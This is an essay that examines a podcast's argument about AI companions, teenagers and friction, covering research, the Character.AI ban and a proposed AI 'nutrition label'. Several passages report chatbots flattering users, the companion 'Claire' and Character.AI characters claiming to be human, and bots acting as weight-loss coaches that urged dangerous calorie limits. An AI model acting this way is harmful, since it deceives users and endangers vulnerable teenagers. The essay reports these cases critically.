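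Pataranutaporn's group had studied a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members who discuss their relationships with chatbots. Many had not sought such a relationship, and Segall cited a figure of just over 10% who developed feelings by accident while using AI for productivity. People join this forum because they have a relationship with a chatbot or are curious about one, so the study can show how attachments begin but not how often ordinary use leads to them.

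Blank (2026), in *What Happens When Teens Replace Friends with AI Chatbots*, reports that three in four American teenagers have tried an AI companion. Their motives are less clear, since a teenager may open one out of boredom. A survey that Brookings cites is more relevant to Segall's point. It found that about 13.1% of American adolescents and young adults had asked generative AI for mental health advice.

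### Friction and rejection

Segall tried frictionless companions herself at a pop-up "AI dating cafe" in New York. StationLM's *My AI Boyfriend* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the episode, records the dates. "John" called her "baby" almost at once, turned her questions back on her and kept praising her smile. "Claire" described herself as "fully human" and backed down only when Segall objected. Segall found the flattery tiresome and left wanting human company. At least some people can therefore resist constant approval, though being happily married and in a noisy bar may have made it easier for Segall.

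The claim that chatbots are too agreeable has better support than one anecdote. Jason Nagata, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, said on an NPR programme that generative AI tends to "reinforce and not challenge", according to StationLM. Pataranutaporn said his group finds excessive praise in many models. He added that some users disliked the safer behaviour of newer models and wanted the old version back, which suggests they valued the agreeableness.

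The step from there to harm is the weakest in the argument. Segall imagined a young man who has never had a girlfriend but has an AI one that does whatever he tells it, and asked how he will react when a real person rejects him. "Friction is what makes us human," she said. She had been working on this idea since the podcast began in March. The first episode, Mostly Human's *Parenting at the Speed of AI, with Dr. Becky*, was about children who grow up with instant answers and constant validation. In Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman's Revealing New Interview*, Segall said she had also talked with Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about friction in childhood and whether AI offers children too many shortcuts.

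The young man Segall describes is hypothetical, and her guests offered more explanation of how he could come to harm than evidence that this happens. Pataranutaporn described a cycle he calls "addictive intelligence". A system gives people something they don't get in life, they come to see it as normal, and then they want a more extreme form of it. He compared this to alcohol and pornography.

Harris cited young Romanian orphans who had food and shelter but little human attention, and infant monkeys raised with an artificial mother, and said that both were stunted. But those children and monkeys had almost no care, while a teenager who uses a chatbot usually still has parents, classmates and teachers. The comparison is therefore useful only if the chatbot displaces those relationships.

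Some recent research points in that direction. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford. It found that the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, and that the link was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. The same pattern could appear if unhappy people confide more, whatever the chatbot does to them. Blank mentions a March 2026 study that linked extended use to loneliness and dependence. Neither account is specifically about teenagers. The psychologists in OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) did discuss children, but said only that long conversations "may" affect their social development.

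Segall's third step is a conjecture for now, because none of these sources follows teenagers from their first AI companion to their first real rejection. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a Stanford report that grew out of a workshop with researchers and AI companies, presents the technology as moving faster than the research on it.

AI companions could also help teenagers socially. A married man at the café told Segall that he used his companion to practise social situations, and Pataranutaporn's group cites early evidence that people can rehearse conversations with a chatbot and carry the skills into real life. A shy 15-year-old might gain the nerve to ask someone out. But if the chatbot always says yes, he gets no practice at being turned down, which is what worries Segall.

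### Why companies have little reason to loosen the attachment

At the café, customers who wanted a longer video call or a more flirtatious date had to buy tokens. Segall found this distasteful and saw it as part of a wider conflict between companies' talk of human flourishing and their need for attention and revenue. Pataranutaporn explained that this conflict could affect a chatbot's replies, because a company that depends on subscriptions can train its model by rewarding whatever keeps people using it. The model may then learn to praise users and call them pet names.

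Harris argued that the incentives would "create the worst possible world" unless policy restrained every competitor at once. He said that Shazeer, Character.AI's co-founder, had told investors the company was trying to replace "your mom", not Google.

Altman described a similar pressure to Segall in April 2026, when he told her that OpenAI had considered putting Sora, its video generator, into ChatGPT. According to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human CEO Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), he said this would have created incentives leading to "decisions to win that we just didn't want to make". He also blamed a shortage of computing power, so it is hard to know how much his concern about incentives influenced the decision.

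Character.AI complicates the argument because it ended open-ended chat with the teenagers it could identify and, as Harrison Dupré reported, was bankrupt less than a year later. Attachment evidently doesn't guarantee a profit, though a company can pursue engagement and still lose money. Character.AI also closed the chats while it faced lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and Pataranutaporn told Segall that all the models "that had lawsuits" had improved significantly. Companies seem willing to weaken attachment when keeping it becomes expensive enough, so Segall's claim is most convincing for companies that nobody is suing or regulating.

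### How Character.AI ended its teenagers' chats

In the second episode, Rachel Poonsiriwong, one of the MIT researchers, cited the under-18 ban as an example of a safety measure that can hurt the people it protects. She called it a much needed step, but thought the company should have considered more carefully how losing the chats would affect the teenagers. Pataranutaporn then suggested that a service could build a "bridge" before it closes, by encouraging users to tell other people what they had told the chatbot.

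Segall asked, "Will companies do that?" She wondered whether people would form deep connections with a product that had a planned ending, and whether a company like OpenAI would want them to leave. She compared this with the dating app Hinge, which advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", a claim she doubted. Pataranutaporn replied that researchers could at least show that a better ending was possible. Segall had moved the conversation from Character.AI to the industry, and did not say what she thought of the ban or how Character.AI carried it out.

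Her doubt applies better to an ongoing business than to the ban. Character.AI had already decided to end these chats, so a kinder farewell would have done little harm to its business. But it wanted the teenagers to keep using Stories and its other creative tools, and a bridge back to their friends might have worked against that.

Poonsiriwong's remark draws on research into what people go through when they lose an AI companion. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) collected posts from five Reddit communities and had 307,717 left after removing deleted and empty ones. A language model identified 86,551 that might describe such a loss, most of them from the Character.AI community. The researchers analysed about 800 posts by hand, stopping when further reading added nothing new to their categories.

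They found that users' reactions depended on how human the companion seemed, whether the loss seemed final, and whom the user held responsible. People who gave their companion a name and a gender tended to grieve more intensely. Those who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. One user kept loading archives of old conversations into the system to bring a companion back, watched her "glitch, and die again", and could not stop. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily.

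By this account, Character.AI's ban was a difficult kind of ending because the company imposed it and a teenager could reasonably hope to undo it by passing an age check, finding another service or turning 18. The paper reports that several users called the ban "absolute hell". It doesn't establish how many of them were teenagers, or that a gentler ending would have helped, since people who leave by choice may have been readier to leave.

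Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed endings for relationships with AI companions. In their prototypes the companion is a cloud, which people don't expect to last and are unlikely to mistake for a human partner. When a user has made some progress with people, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the connection. The cloud says goodbye and tells the user that what they practised will "leave with you, not with me". The app then shows them what they have managed with real people. The researchers made these screens to start discussion among designers. The screens also illustrate Segall's problem, because the app encourages users to leave just as it begins to help them.

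### The nutrition label

Segall's most concrete request is for a "nutrition label" for AI. She said that, as the mother of a one-year-old, she would like to turn a product over and see which systems are better for her son and which are harmful. Jennifer Pfister, who manages the MIT programme, likened it to comparing pizzas in a supermarket.

The label would draw on a benchmark, a standard set of tests that lets researchers compare models. Most benchmarks measure how well a model solves problems, but MIT's measures how it behaves towards people in three areas: socialisation, learning and mental health. Pfister gave the example of two AI tutors that may be equally good at mathematics. One gives the student the answer, while the other, which is the only one likely to teach the student any mathematics, asks questions until the student works it out. Researchers from universities, industry and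 government helped choose the behaviours to test.

Pataranutaporn said that models now encourage self-harm less than they did a year earlier but still handle anorexia, psychosis and addiction badly. He singled out GPT-5 as an improvement on its predecessor. Open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, scored very low, and he thought this was because nobody takes responsibility for their safeguards. He gave no scores on the podcast to show how large these differences were.

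The weakness on eating disorders matters for teenagers. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) catalogues reported cases of harm, including Character.AI chatbots that posed as weight-loss coaches or recovery guides, suggested eating dangerously few calories and discouraged users from seeking help.

On addiction, Pataranutaporn said that models don't push back as people use them more, and he suspected that pushing back would go against the companies' incentives. Another reason may be that excessive use builds up over weeks, so a model can't respond to it the way it can to a suicidal message in the conversation unless the company tracks the hours and gives the model that information.

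A label would suit Ambrose, who prefers transparency to bans. It would probably not have helped Garcia, who had never heard of Character.AI. A model's score may also be a poor guide to a particular character, since the same model played both therapists and school bullies. A benchmark made of single questions would miss a drift like the one in Segall's bully test. Pataranutaporn said the group was still working out what should go on the label.

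### Her concessions and a ban by age

Segall sees good as well as bad in AI companions. She read out posts from adults who were happy with theirs, including a retired man who wrote that he was "having a blast". William Haseltine's *How People Are Finding Love in Artificial Minds* summarises a study in which roughly one in four users felt less lonely and more emotionally stable, although a smaller group struggled to balance their AI partner with real relationships. Segall also told Harris that many people can't afford a therapist and that AI could widen access. Mostly Human's episode list shows that she had devoted an April episode to the co-founder of Ash, a mental health support app.

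Most of this is compatible with an age ban, which would not affect the retired man or Segall's own ChatGPT habit. Access to therapy is harder to reconcile with a ban, because some of the people who turn to AI for help are adolescents. Harris proposed changing the design. He thought AI could guide people through reflective exercises or cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment for unhelpful patterns of thought, without pretending to sympathise.

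Then there is her son. Segall called his future use of AI "an inevitability", and the nutrition label makes most sense for a parent who expects to choose among products. But she meant AI in general, and she is in no hurry. When Altman said he hoped she wasn't letting the boy use it yet, she answered, "I am absolutely not letting him use it," according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes...*

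Near the end of the second episode, Segall asked which chatbot would be safest if her son, when older, wanted a relationship with one. Pataranutaporn found the question hard and talked about GPT-5's progress. Pfister rejected the premise, saying that children should not have romantic relationships with any chatbot and that she would want her own children to have the friction of a human relationship. Segall neither agreed nor disagreed, and then read from the group's earlier paper.

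Pfister's answer follows more naturally from Segall's argument than the label does. A companion could pass every test on self-harm and still never reject a user. Designers could make it disagree more, but a teenager can delete a chatbot that rejects him and start another. If children need friction, safer companions solve only part of the problem, and Segall's concessions about adults and about AI in general give no reason to let children have companions.

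In June, Segall interviewed two Apple executives who had taken a different approach. Craig Federighi, the company's software chief, told her that many chatbots try to pull users in through engagement and sycophancy, and that "Siri's not into that" if someone attempts a romance, as AppleInsider reported. MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026) describes the new Siri as a utility, not a companion. Federighi was promoting a product, and Apple loses little by this approach because it earns most of its money from devices and services. Still, a company whose assistant declines romance with everyone doesn't need to identify which users are teenagers, although adults who want such a relationship can't have one with that assistant.

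Character.AI kept its companions but tried to stop children from using them. Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked characters on the service in November 2026 whether they were human. One answered, "Yes, I am," and a chatbot playing Oscar Wilde said it was "quite human". An adult may take these answers as part of the act, but a teenager whom the age checks miss will get the same ones.
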